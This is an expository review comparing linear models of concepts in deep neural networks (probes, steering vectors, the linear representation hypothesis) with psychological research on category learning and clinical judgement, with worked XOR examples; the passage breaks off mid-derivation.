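# Linear models of concepts in human cognition and in deep neural networks: evidence and limits of the comparison

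## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

In a linear model of concepts, a brain or an artificial neural network stores each concept, such as "dog", "red" or "true", as a direction in its activity, and recognises the concept by taking a fixed weighted sum of that activity. Neuroscientists use such models to work out what an animal is seeing from recordings of its neurons. Machine-learning researchers use them to find, and sometimes change, what a language model or an image classifier represents. Some researchers also think that brains and deep networks (artificial networks with many layers) both represent concepts this way.

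The evidence comes from behavioural experiments, neural recordings, classifiers trained on network activity, experiments that alter that activity, direct comparisons of networks with brains, and mathematics. Much of it relies on linear tools, which can work even when the system being studied is not linear. The word "linear" also covers several properties, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. After defining a few terms, this section illustrates the differences with an example small enough to work by hand.

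### Activation vectors and weighted sums

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and then applies a nonlinearity, which is any operation whose output is not a weighted sum of its inputs. A common one replaces negative totals with zero. A given input, such as a photograph, produces a level of activity in each unit of a layer, and the list of these levels is the activation vector. For a brain, the list gives the activity of every recorded neuron. A list of 1,000 numbers marks one point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers marks a point on a map.

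A concept here means a category or property that an input can have, usually called a "feature" in machine learning. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space along which activity moves when a concept is present or grows stronger. A researcher can try to recover a concept from an activation vector with a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. For a yes-or-no answer, the readout also checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a "hyperplane" in more. Two classes are linearly separable when one such boundary can divide them without error.

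### Four objects

Suppose a system has two units and takes only four objects as input. The first unit's activity, s, is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The second unit's activity, c, is +1 for a red object and −1 for a blue one. The last column of the table gives the product of s and c, which the system does not yet compute.

| Object | s | c | s·c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red square | +1 | +1 | +1 |
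| Blue square | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Red circle | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Shape can be read from a weighted sum of s and c. With a weight of 1 on s and 0 on c, the sum is positive for squares and negative for circles. Colour can be read the same way with the weights swapped.

No weighted sum can pick out "red square or blue circle". This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem, in which the answer depends on whether the two properties agree, and neither property alone gives any clue to it. If weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b worked, w₁s + w₂c + b would be positive for the red square and the blue circle and negative for the other two objects. The totals for the red square and the blue circle, w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b, add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The totals for the blue square and the red circle, w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b, also add up to 2b, so b would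 have to be negative too, which is impossible. Plotted by s and c, the four objects sit at the corners of a square with the two targets at opposite corners, and no straight line separates the targets from the other two.

Adding a third unit that carries s·c makes the concept linearly separable, because a readout can ignore the first two units and check whether the third is positive. This changes the code without changing the concept, so linear separability is a property of a concept together with a code. A linear readout may therefore succeed because of an earlier nonlinear step, in this case a multiplication.

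The three-unit code also shows how easy linear separability can be to achieve. The four objects sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can split those corners into any two groups, including groups that nobody would call a concept. With enough units and few enough inputs, a linear readout can recover almost any grouping of the inputs.

### Five claims that share a word

In its strongest sense, "linear" describes the whole function f from input to output, and means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(kx) = k·f(x). Neither deep networks nor brains are linear in this sense. A stack of purely linear layers, however deep, is equivalent to a single weighted sum, so it could never solve XOR from the two-unit code. People can solve an XOR problem when asked to sort red squares and blue circles from the rest. This kind of linearity can be tested from inputs and outputs alone, by scaling an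 input or adding two together and checking whether the output scales or adds in the same way.

A much weaker claim is that a linear readout can recover one concept at one stage of processing. Researchers usually test this in a network by training a linear readout, called a linear probe, to recover the concept from the network's activations, and then checking it on new inputs. Neuroscientists do the same with recordings from neurons.

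A concept can pass that test and still have no constant direction. In the three-unit code, the step from red circle to red square changes the activity by (2, 0, 2), and the step from blue circle to blue square changes it by (2, 0, −2). These two vectors are at right angles. A readout that follows the red step computes s + s·c, which gives +2 for the red square, −2 for the red circle and 0 for both blue objects. Shape can be read from s alone, but someone who learned to read it by following the red step could only guess the shape of blue objects.

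Two measurements help show whether a concept keeps the same direction across contexts. The abstraction score, which neuroscientists also call parallelism, is the cosine similarity between a concept's directions in two contexts. It is 1 if the directions are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. Cross-condition generalization is the accuracy in one context of a readout trained in another. The three-unit code has an abstraction score of 0 and generalizes at chance. A concept's direction can also be partly consistent across contexts. Halving the activity of the product unit raises the abstraction score to 0.6. A readout trained on red objects then classifies both blue ones correctly, and XOR is still readable, with a smaller margin for noise.

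Real image models can also represent a concept with a consistent direction within one kind of picture but not across kinds. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into an activation vector. They chose concepts that appear in very different kinds of picture, such as the number three in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within each kind, they matched images of two with similar images of three, subtracted the activation vectors, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. The differences between two and three agreed beyond chance in every model and every kind of image. Across kinds, the directions agreed beyond chance in only 46.9% of comparisons. The figure was 18.3% for the change from dry to wet and 81.7% for ancient to modern. In one model trained on labelled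 images, the typical cosine was 0.50 within dots and 0.59 within fingers, but 0.04 when the researchers applied the dots direction to fingers. Models with more consistent directions within one kind of image also tended to share more of them across kinds. Sonthalia and colleagues also distinguish a constant direction from additivity, a stricter property that requires the concept to add a vector of the same direction and length every time.

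A direction can be constant without the system using it. To show that the system uses it, researchers must change the activity along the direction and check whether the output changes to match. In networks, they often do this with a steering vector, which they add to the activations to change how strongly a concept shapes the output.

Even a perfect probe's weights can make a poor steering vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that probe weights and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose, for the four objects, that the first unit carries s + c and the second carries c. Turning a circle into a square then moves the activity by (2, 0), whatever the colour. Reading shape requires subtracting the second unit from the first, so the readout weights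 are (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from that movement. Adding those weights to a red circle, at (0, 1), gives (1, 0), which decodes as a square halfway between red and blue.

Comparisons between networks and brains usually test a further claim, that a linear map takes one system's activity to the other's. The standard tool is an encoding model, typically a linear regression that predicts brain responses from features of the stimulus, which can be a network's activations. Such a map may exist in only one direction. Dropping the third unit turns the three-unit code into the two-unit code, but no linear map reverses this, because no weighted sum of s and c yields s·c. A good map also doesn't imply that either system represents any particular concept linearly. If each system had only a single unit carrying s·c, a linear map would match them perfectly, but neither shape nor colour could be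 read from either system.

### The "almost linear" network

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (Millidge, 2023) is an optimistic blog post that Millidge marked as "pretty speculative". He argued that if networks are nearly linear inside, people who find the right directions can detect, amplify or remove what a network represents, and might for instance build an internal lie detector. He based this on fifteen pieces of circumstantial evidence, which bear on quite different claims.

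Some of the listed evidence comes from reading information out of networks. Linear probes recover a fair amount of it. The "logit lens", which applies a language model's final output step to its earlier layers, gives sensible results, and a method from Colin Burns finds a linear direction for truth without labelled examples. Other evidence comes from interventions. Moving along certain directions inside an image generator produces recognisable changes, such as sunglasses or long hair on a face, and erasing a linear subspace often removes a concept. The list also includes linear maps between different models, and between models of different media. Its only item about the brain is that linear methods work "pretty tolerably well in neuroscience".

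Six of the fifteen concern a network's weights rather than its activations. Averaging the weights of two trained models, or of successive snapshots from one training run, can produce a network that still works, and so can adding together the changes from separate rounds of fine-tuning. These results are surprising, but they bear only indirectly on how a network represents "dog" or "red" while it processes an input.

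One reader called the whole list a non sequitur and proposed checking directly whether a network's output scales and adds with its input. Millidge replied that he meant the latent features, the concepts in a network's internal activity, and not the input-output function, whose linearity is "clearly false". He suggested a simplified picture in which one nonlinear function encodes the input x as an internal vector z and another decodes z into the output. The hypothesis is that z is approximately linear, so that adding or rescaling such vectors makes the decoder produce outputs with the corresponding concepts combined or strengthened. If so, concepts have constant directions that the network also uses, which probes alone cannot establish.

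Another reader cited counter-evidence, including work on erasing concepts that found nonlinear components in their encodings. Millidge replied with a "completely uncalibrated" estimate that networks are probably "90% linear" in their feature representations. This is hard to confirm because it could mean that nine in ten concepts have a direction, or that a direction captures nine tenths of how each concept affects the activity, and the two would need different tests. The figure is best read as a statement of how confident he felt. His own list of explanations also included the possibility that people notice only the linear structure and miss the rest, which would defeat his argument.

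### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to cognitive science. Pitz and colleagues used it in 1976 for the idea that people encode samples of numbers along an imaginary number line, and Zentall used it in 2001 for the way animals order stimuli. Neither use is about directions in neural activity, so this is the history of the phrase more than of the idea.

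Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, credit the idea of linear representation to work from 2013, 2016 and 2020. The 2013 work, by Mikolov and colleagues, found that in word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Results depended a lot on the test, however. Lee and colleagues note that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on analogies of this sort but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

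*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that made the phrase common in machine learning. The survey's search found two new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Under the 2022 definition, each concept i has a direction Wᵢ, and a layer's activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is how strongly concept i is present. A layer can represent more concepts than it has units through superposition, which means storing concepts along directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal.

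Elhage and colleagues add that the concepts themselves are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input", and that only the step from concepts to activations is linear. In the four-object example, computing s·c takes a multiplication, but the product unit gives the result a direction of its own. They also explain that this format would be useful to a network because the next layer begins with a weighted sum, so a single unit there can pick out any concept that has a direction. A concept in a nonlinear format would take more than one step to retrieve.

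In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-authored this definition in 2022, wrote that it had conflated the claim that every concept is one-dimensional with the claim that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thought the second claim was deeper and proposed reserving "linear" for it, so that a concept could spread over several dimensions and still count as linear.

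The hypothesis has a strong form, on which all the concepts a network uses are linear directions, and a weak form, on which some are. Smith (2024) drew this distinction in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the strong form slightly less strictly, as covering "all or the vast majority" of concepts. Smith, who was working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, and he warned that finding more examples of linear representation does little to support the strong form. He later thought the title should have said "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong". He also narrowed the weak form to the claim that one can often find networks representing things with a linear direction.

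In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and said he had soon turned from asking whether it was true to asking what it meant. He found three meanings in work on language models, with no obvious connection between them: constant offsets between word vectors, prediction by a linear classifier, and steering vectors. He argued that they coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles, though Lee and colleagues note that the proof covers only a model's last layer.

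Lee and colleagues find the weak form, that some concepts are represented linearly, more troublesome because no counterexample can refute it. Its defender can always reply that the concept in question was not one of the "some". A single counterexample refutes the strong form, that all concepts are represented linearly, and Lee and colleagues cite several, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They propose that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset. The network then represents the concept linearly if there are weights W and a constant b for which the readout W·a + b, applied to the activation vector a, has an average error on that dataset no greater than a stated tolerance. Showing that the network also uses the representation requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

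The scheme also applies to brains, with an animal and a brain area in place of a model and a layer. Under this scheme, the claim that brains and networks both represent concepts linearly is a very long list of separate hypotheses, and confirming one does not guarantee that another will hold.

Whether probes find a linear representation can depend on which concept the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The XOR problem would explain the gap. A stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, so colour is the product of ownership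 and turn. If the network represents ownership and turn separately but not their product, no weighted sum will give the colour. A researcher who tested only black and white could easily have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

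## Experiments on how people learn categories

Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have taught people artificial categories to find out how they classify things. In a typical experiment, participants see simple shapes that differ in features such as colour and size. They assign each shape to one of two categories, learn whether they were right, and continue until they stop making mistakes or run out of trials. Because the experimenter chooses the features, they can easily work out whether a weighted sum of those features could separate the categories.

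People can learn XOR categories, so they can't be relying only on a weighted sum of the experimenter's features. They may still lean towards linear rules, which would make linearly separable categories easier to learn. Prototype models and exemplar models, the two main families of psychological model, make opposite predictions in some experiments about whether these categories are easier.

### Prototype models

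In a prototype model, people combine the members of each category into a prototype, a typical member that is usually an average, and put a new item in the category whose prototype it most resembles. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) reviewed two findings that seemed to support this idea. People classify a category's prototype almost as quickly and accurately as the examples they trained on, even if they have never seen the prototype. Over several days, they also forget the training examples more than the prototype.

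A model with one prototype per category always draws a flat boundary. Suppose that pA and pB are the prototypes of categories A and B, and that x is a new item, each written as a list of feature values. The item is nearer to A's prototype when

|x − pA|² < |x − pB|².

Multiplying out both sides gives

|x|² − 2pA·x + |pA|² < |x|² − 2pB·x + |pB|²,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The |x|² terms cancel, which leaves

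2(pA − pB)·x > |pA|² − |pB|².

The left side is a weighted sum of the item's features. The right side does not depend on the item, so it acts as a threshold. A prototype model is therefore a linear readout whose weights come from the difference between two averages.

Such a model can't solve the XOR problem. Of the four objects from the previous section, the red square (+1, +1) and the blue circle (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), and so do the other two. The two prototypes are the same, so the model does no better than chance.

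### Exemplar models

Medin and Schaffer proposed instead that people store individual examples, or exemplars, and classify a new item by its similarity to them. In their model, the similarity between two items is the product of one number per feature. The number is 1 if the items match on that feature and between 0 and 1 if they differ, with smaller numbers for more noticeable differences. One large difference can therefore outweigh many matches. For example, a mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but people don't classify it as one. In the model, the probability of choosing category A is the item's total similarity to the stored members of A divided by its total similarity to all stored exemplars.

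This rule solves XOR. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by s. A red square has a similarity of 1 to the stored red square and s² to the blue circle, which differs from it in both features, so its total similarity to its own category is 1 + s². Its similarity to the blue square and to the red circle is s each, so its total similarity to the other category is 2s. The first total exceeds the second by (1 − s)², which is positive whenever s is below 1. The same calculation works for the other three objects. The model succeeds because one very close match and one poor match add up to more than two moderate ones, whereas counting shared features would give both pairs the same total.

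In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer found that their model consistently accounted for people's responses better than models that add up evidence from separate features.

Robert Nosofsky extended the exemplar model in 1986 to features that vary continuously. In a common version of his "generalized context model", the similarity between items x and y is

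exp(−c(α₁|x₁ − y₁| + α₂|x₂ − y₂| + …)).

Each α is an attention weight that sets how much a feature counts, and c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this formula keeps Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule. In the space of possible items, the boundary between two categories lies where an item's summed similarity to the stored exemplars of each category is equal, so the boundary can curve around a cluster of exemplars or even enclose it.

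### The six category types

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published the best-known experiment on how people learn categories in 1961. They used eight stimuli that combined three two-valued features, such as square or triangle, black or white, and large or small. Eight such shapes can be divided into two groups of four in many ways, but every division is one of six types if we ignore which features and values play which role.

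Their study had only six participants. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, repeated it with 120 students. Each student learned two of the six problems, so 40 students attempted each one. A student finished a problem after four consecutive error-free runs of eight trials, or after 400 trials. The table below gives an example of category A for each type and the average error rate over 400 trials, assuming that students who finished early would have made no further errors.

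| Type | Example of category A | Linearly separable? | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Squares | Yes | 1.0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | No | 3.2% |
| III | Large squares and small black shapes | No | 6.1% |
| IV | Shapes with at least two of the features square, black and large | Yes | 6.5% |
| V | Squares, but with the small white triangle in place of the small white square | No | 7.5% |
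| VI | Shapes with an odd number of the features square, black and large | No | 14.3% |

Type II is an XOR problem with an irrelevant third feature. Type IV is linearly separable, because a readout can count how many of the three features a shape has. Yet the students made about 26 errors each on Type IV and 13 on Type II. In the third block of 16 trials, they were still wrong 22% of the time on Type IV, compared with 8% on Type II. Type IV was also no easier than Types III and V, which are not linearly separable, and the small differences among these three types were not statistically significant. Shepard and colleagues had found the same order of difficulty.

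This is evidence against a general preference for linear rules, but it doesn't isolate the effect of linear separability, because Type II depends on two features and Type IV on three. The easiest problem, Type I, is also linearly separable. Shepard and colleagues suggested that people learn to focus on the features that matter. Doing so helps with Type II, where they can ignore size, but not with Types III, IV and V, where all three features matter.

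In the exemplar model, shifting attention between features can reverse which of Type II and Type IV is easier. Suppose that all eight items are in memory and that a mismatch on any of the three features multiplies similarity by 0.3. The model then gives the right answer 72% of the time on Type IV and 64% of the time on Type II, whereas people do better on Type II. Now suppose that in Type II the same total attention goes to shape and colour alone, so that a mismatch on either one multiplies similarity by about 0.16. Accuracy on Type II rises to 76%, which is higher than on Type IV.

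This explanation implies that Type II should lose its advantage when people can't attend to features separately. For instance, the brightness and saturation of a colour are much harder to attend to separately than the size and shape of a drawing. Psychologists later ran the six problems with features that are hard to separate, and people found Type II harder than Types III, IV and V, as exemplar models had predicted. Whether an XOR category is easier to learn than a linearly separable one therefore depends partly on which features the experimenter uses.

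### Tests that control for similarity

Across four experiments, Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint on how people classify. The last two experiments matter most because they compared a linearly separable problem with a non-separable one whose categories were equally coherent. On average, members of the same category shared as many features in one problem as in the other, and so did members of different categories.

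Participants in the fourth experiment learned to classify photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and smile. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz later used the same two problems with geometric shapes in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint* (2020). The table shows one version of each problem.

| Problem | Category A | Category B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linearly separable | Large black triangle, large white square, small black square | Large white triangle, small black triangle, small white square |
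| Not linearly separable | Large black triangle, small black square, small white square | Small black triangle, large white triangle, large white square |

In the separable problem, each member of A has exactly one of three features (triangular, white, small), and each member of B has exactly two. In the non-separable problem, small shapes mostly belong to A and large ones to B, but the two black triangles are exceptions.

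A prototype model predicts that the separable problem is easier. An exemplar model predicts the reverse, because in the non-separable problem each category contains two shapes that differ in only one feature, whereas in the separable problem every such pair is split between A and B. If the exemplar model weights the three features equally and multiplies similarity by 0.3 for each mismatch, it is 71% accurate on the non-separable problem and 65% accurate on the separable one.

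In their fourth experiment, Medin and Schwanenflugel found no significant difference in errors between people learning linearly separable categories and people learning non-separable ones. Levering and colleagues thought that this influential result was weaker than its reputation suggests. Each group had only 16 people, and only 11 of the 32 participants completed two blocks without an error. The non-separable group was right 65% of the time, but anyone who used a single feature and ignored the exceptions would have scored about the same, so those participants could have been using an imperfect linear rule.

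Levering and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment with 270 students and more training. Students who learned the non-separable problem did better than those who learned the separable one, averaging 81% compared with 75% during training, and 92% compared with 84% in a final test without feedback. The exceptions were harder to learn than other shapes, but most students learned them. Of the 126 students with the non-separable problem, 18 misclassified an exception in the final test, and only three got both wrong, as a learner with a purely linear boundary would.

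The final test also included the two shapes missing from training. For students who had learned the separable problem shown in the table, these were the large black square, which has none of the three features, and the small white triangle, which has all three. A student who counted features would put the square in A and the triangle in B. The students performed at chance on these two shapes, including the 67 who classified all six familiar shapes correctly. People can evidently master a linearly separable category without learning a linear rule that they can apply to new items.

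This last result is also hard to explain with exemplar models. The large black square differs from every member of A in one feature and from every member of B in two, so similarity should favour A. With only six shapes to learn, some students may have memorised each one. Levering and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the main explanation, because memorising six answers should be equally hard in both problems.

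Small categories may still give memorising examples an unusual advantage. In *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997), Smith, Murray and Minda repeated earlier experiments, but with more examples in each category and clearer differences between categories. Their data and modelling suggested that prototypes and linear separability may have a stronger influence under those conditions. Blair and Homa (2001) also reported results that favour linearly separable categories. Levering and colleagues accept that their finding may not extend to larger categories or to more than two categories, but they say the studies with contrary results arguably lacked the same controls for similarity.

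### Categories in everyday language

Ordinary categories such as "bird" have many more members than the categories in these experiments. In 2004, psychologists in Leuven and London studied 13 pairs of related categories, such as birds and mammals, or toiletries and sewing gear. Flemish speakers listed members of the categories and their typical features, and a smaller group judged which features each member had. The researchers used these judgements to place the items on maps of two to five dimensions, with similar items close together, and then looked for the flat boundary that best divided each pair of categories.

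Seven of the eight pairs of plant and animal categories separated perfectly with two dimensions, and the eighth, fruits and vegetables, needed five. None of the five artefact pairs separated perfectly, even with five dimensions. For kitchen utensils and tableware, the best line on the two-dimensional map classified 73% of items correctly, compared with 57% if every item were labelled a kitchen utensil. Some items, such as buckets, plausibly belong to two categories, so in a second experiment the researchers had 11 people choose one category for each item. Vehicles and construction machines then became separable with four dimensions, but the other four artefact pairs did not.

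The maps could not fit just any categories. When the researchers assigned items to categories at random, the best boundaries usually classified about 25% fewer of them correctly. But the maps came from features that people considered typical of these same categories, which are much more informative than arbitrary properties such as size or colour. The result shows that a linear readout from well-chosen features can recover many everyday categories, but not that people use one. Similarity can also fail, as with the sperm whale, whose features placed it among the fish on every map although some participants called it a mammal.

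The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors represents objects as points in a "conceptual space", whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. In 2000 he made the related proposal that a natural property occupies a convex region of this space, meaning that everything between any two points in the region is also in it. If two shades are both red, for instance, every shade between them should be red too.

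Convexity is a weaker requirement than a single flat boundary between a concept and everything else. "Lukewarm" covers a convex stretch of the temperature scale, but separating it from both cold and hot takes two thresholds. Similarly, in a prototype model with several categories, the boundary between any two prototypes is flat, so the items nearest to a given prototype form a convex region, but it may take several boundaries to separate that region from the others.

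An XOR division fails even the weaker test of convexity. The point halfway between a red square and a blue circle is also halfway between a blue square and a red circle, so at least one of the two categories must have a gap. In Gärdenfors's view, people can learn such a category, but it is not a natural concept. Some ordinary words also seem to violate convexity. When researchers mapped the similarity of photographed bottles, jars and other containers, the objects that shared a name did not form convex regions.

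### Rules and gradual learning

Some experiments have found that people learn linearly separable categories more easily than non-separable ones, while others have found the opposite or no difference. Some psychologists think the results differ because people have more than one way to learn a category. In a common version of this view, people can either search for an explicit rule or learn more gradually to combine several cues.

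Someone searching for a rule tries a hypothesis, such as "black squares and white triangles", and drops it if it fails. A category's difficulty then depends on how hard its rule is to find and remember, which has little to do with whether the boundary is flat. A gradual learner adjusts their responses after feedback and may be unable to explain how they decide. Linear separability could therefore matter for gradual learning but not for rule search, so an experiment's result would depend on which of the two its materials encourage. "At least two of square, black and large" suits a learner who adds up cues, but it is a more complicated rule to discover than the two-feature rule for Type II.

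According to *Category learning in rhesus monkeys*, Shepard and colleagues originally explained the six types by describing participants as choosing hypotheses and applying rules, possibly with the help of language. Levering and colleagues found signs of mixed strategies even within a single problem. Of the 88 students who had more trouble with the exceptions than with other shapes, 56 made errors that fitted a one-feature rule plus memorised exceptions, and the other 32 did not. Some learners could therefore realistically have used a flat boundary supplemented by memory, but not a flat boundary alone.

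Other researchers think one system is enough. Nosofsky and Johansen offer an exemplar-based interpretation in which similarity changes with the context. People can shift their attention between features and become more or less sensitive to small differences. In the calculation for Type II above, a shift of attention alone was enough to reverse the order of difficulty.

Accuracy alone can't easily settle this dispute, because a switch of strategy and a shift of attention may both make the same category easier to learn. Either explanation can also fit almost any result if researchers choose the strategy or the attention weights after seeing the data. One prediction of the attention account has succeeded, the reversal with features that are hard to separate. A multiple-systems account needs similar predictions about which strategy people will use.

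### Linear readouts from learned features

Researchers can compare neural networks with people in more detail by training the networks on the same problems and checking whether the ones people find hard are also hard for the networks. Kruschke turned the exemplar model into a network called ALCOVE. Each unit in its middle layer responds according to how similar an item is to one exemplar. Each category has an output unit that computes a weighted sum of these responses. Training adjusts these weights and the attention given to each feature.

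Kruschke reported that ALCOVE matches the course of human learning better than standard back-propagation does in many situations. Back-propagation, the usual way of training deep networks, calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Levering and colleagues note that critics have used Medin and Schwanenflugel's result to argue that networks trained this way are too sensitive to linear boundaries. According to these critics, ranking categories by how hard they are to learn gives a different order for such networks than for people.

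Nosofsky and colleagues fitted four models to their students' learning curves for the six types, and ALCOVE fit best overall. Levering and colleagues also simulated their two problems with ALCOVE and with a version that stored a prototype for each category instead of exemplars. Both versions had four adjustable parameters and could shift attention between features. Only the exemplar version could account for the advantage of the non-separable problem.

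Levering and colleagues also tested DIVA, a network that builds its own internal features instead of storing exemplars. DIVA learns to recode each item in a middle layer and then reconstruct the item's original features, with a separate set of outputs for each category. It chooses the category whose outputs reconstruct the item best. DIVA also accounted for the advantage of the non-separable problem, so we cannot tell from the students' behaviour whether they stored individual shapes or learned more general features.

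ALCOVE's success is also consistent with linear readouts, because its last step before choosing a response is a weighted sum. Suppose its middle layer has one unit for each of the four coloured shapes, in the order red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle, and each mismatch again multiplies similarity by s. A red square then produces the activation vector (1, s, s, s²). An output unit with weights of +1, −1, −1 and +1 has a total of (1 − s)² for the red square and the blue circle, and −(1 − s)² for the other two objects. The similarity units therefore make the XOR category linearly separable, as the product unit did in the previous section.

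Experiments on category learning rule out a single linear rule over the features that the experimenter supplies, but they can't rule out a linear readout from features that the learner has built, unless there is independent evidence of what those features are. With enough features of its own, a learner can make any grouping linearly separable.

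## Studies of human judgement, similarity and analogy

Psychologists have also fitted linear and vector models to the answers people give when they rate patients, compare objects or complete analogies. These models often predict the answers well, but psychologists have debated since at least 1960 what this shows about how people reach those answers.

### Expert judgement

According to Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested in 1923 using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists later applied the idea to clinicians. In this method, an expert rates many cases, each described by the same few numbers, called cues. A linear regression then finds the weighted sum of the cues that best matches the ratings.

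Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted a weighted sum of nine cues to the ratings of each of two judges, who had used those cues to rate the intelligence of 100 people. The best weighted sums correlated 0.948 and 0.829 with the two judges' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the mismatch came from the judges' inconsistency, which Hoffman estimated by having them rate the same profiles again several days later. After he corrected for it, the weighted sum predicted the first judge's ratings almost completely but left 17.7% of the variation in the second judge's ratings unexplained.

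Hoffman also discussed a counselling psychologist, "D", who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D said he looked for an overall pattern, cared most about extreme scores, and treated some scores as pairs that mattered only when both were very high or very low. A model built from this description, with products of scores and extra weight for extreme ones, correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted that this was a sample of one.

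Hoffman also warned that even a model that predicted every judgement perfectly would not reveal the mental process behind them. One judge might add two positive scores X and Y while another computed √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which always gives the same answer. He called such models "paramorphic", a term he borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both CaCO₃ but have different crystal structures, so the formula is correct for both but does not distinguish them.

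### Why a weighted sum fits so often

Even rules that give different answers can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a clinician sees two symptom scores, each from 1 to 3, and rates severity by multiplying them. The table shows the nine possible ratings, with the predictions of the best weighted sum in brackets. That sum is twice the first score plus twice the second, minus 4.

| | Second score 1 | Second score 2 | Second score 3 |
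| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First score 1 | 1 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (4) |
| First score 2 | 2 (2) | 4 (4) | 6 (6) |
| First score 3 | 3 (4) | 6 (6) | 9 (8) |

The weighted sum is never off by more than 1, and its correlation with the ratings is 0.96. A clinician who used only the lower of the two scores would also look fairly linear, with a correlation of 0.84. Under both rules, raising a score never lowers the rating, whatever the other score is. Dawes calls this relationship "conditionally monotone" and argues that linear models work well when it holds.

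A linear model fits poorly when a cue can raise or lower the judgement depending on another cue. Suppose a clinician's rating is the product of two scores that each run from −1 to 1. A higher first score raises the rating when the second score is positive and lowers it when the second is negative, as in the XOR problem. If the scores are independent and evenly spread over that range, no weighted sum of them correlates with the ratings.

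An experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), which Dawes describes, shows that adding variables can closely approximate a rule that multiplies them. Participants learned to estimate the value of ellipses that varied in size, elongation and greyness. An ellipse's true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its values on the three dimensions. Adding the three dimensions with equal weights gave totals that correlated 0.97 with the true values. The participants' own estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values.

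To detect multiplication, a researcher has to check whether one cue's effect depends on the value of another. In the table, raising the first score from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the rating if the second score is 1, but 6 if the second score is 3. With a weighted sum, both increases would be the same. In the 1960s, researchers looked for such interactions in the judgements of radiologists who were deciding whether stomach ulcers were malignant. The radiologists often took combinations of signs into account, but a weighted sum predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

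### Clinicians and models of clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 patients diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw each patient's eleven scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient from least to most psychotic. Clinicians believed that telling psychosis from neurosis depended on patterns among the scores, so the task should have favoured nonlinear judgement. On average, a weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.77 with a psychologist's ratings.

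Goldberg then compared each psychologist's accuracy with that of the weighted sum fitted to their judgements. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model predicted the actual diagnoses better than the psychologist did, although the typical correlations were only 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the people. When he built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

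This might suggest that the psychologists were really computing weighted sums and making random slips. Goldberg's analysis shows that there was slightly more to it. It splits a judge's accuracy into a linear part and a remainder:

judge's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a second weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums, and C is the correlation between their prediction errors. The second sum, which serves as a model of the judge, predicts the diagnoses with accuracy G·Rₑ.

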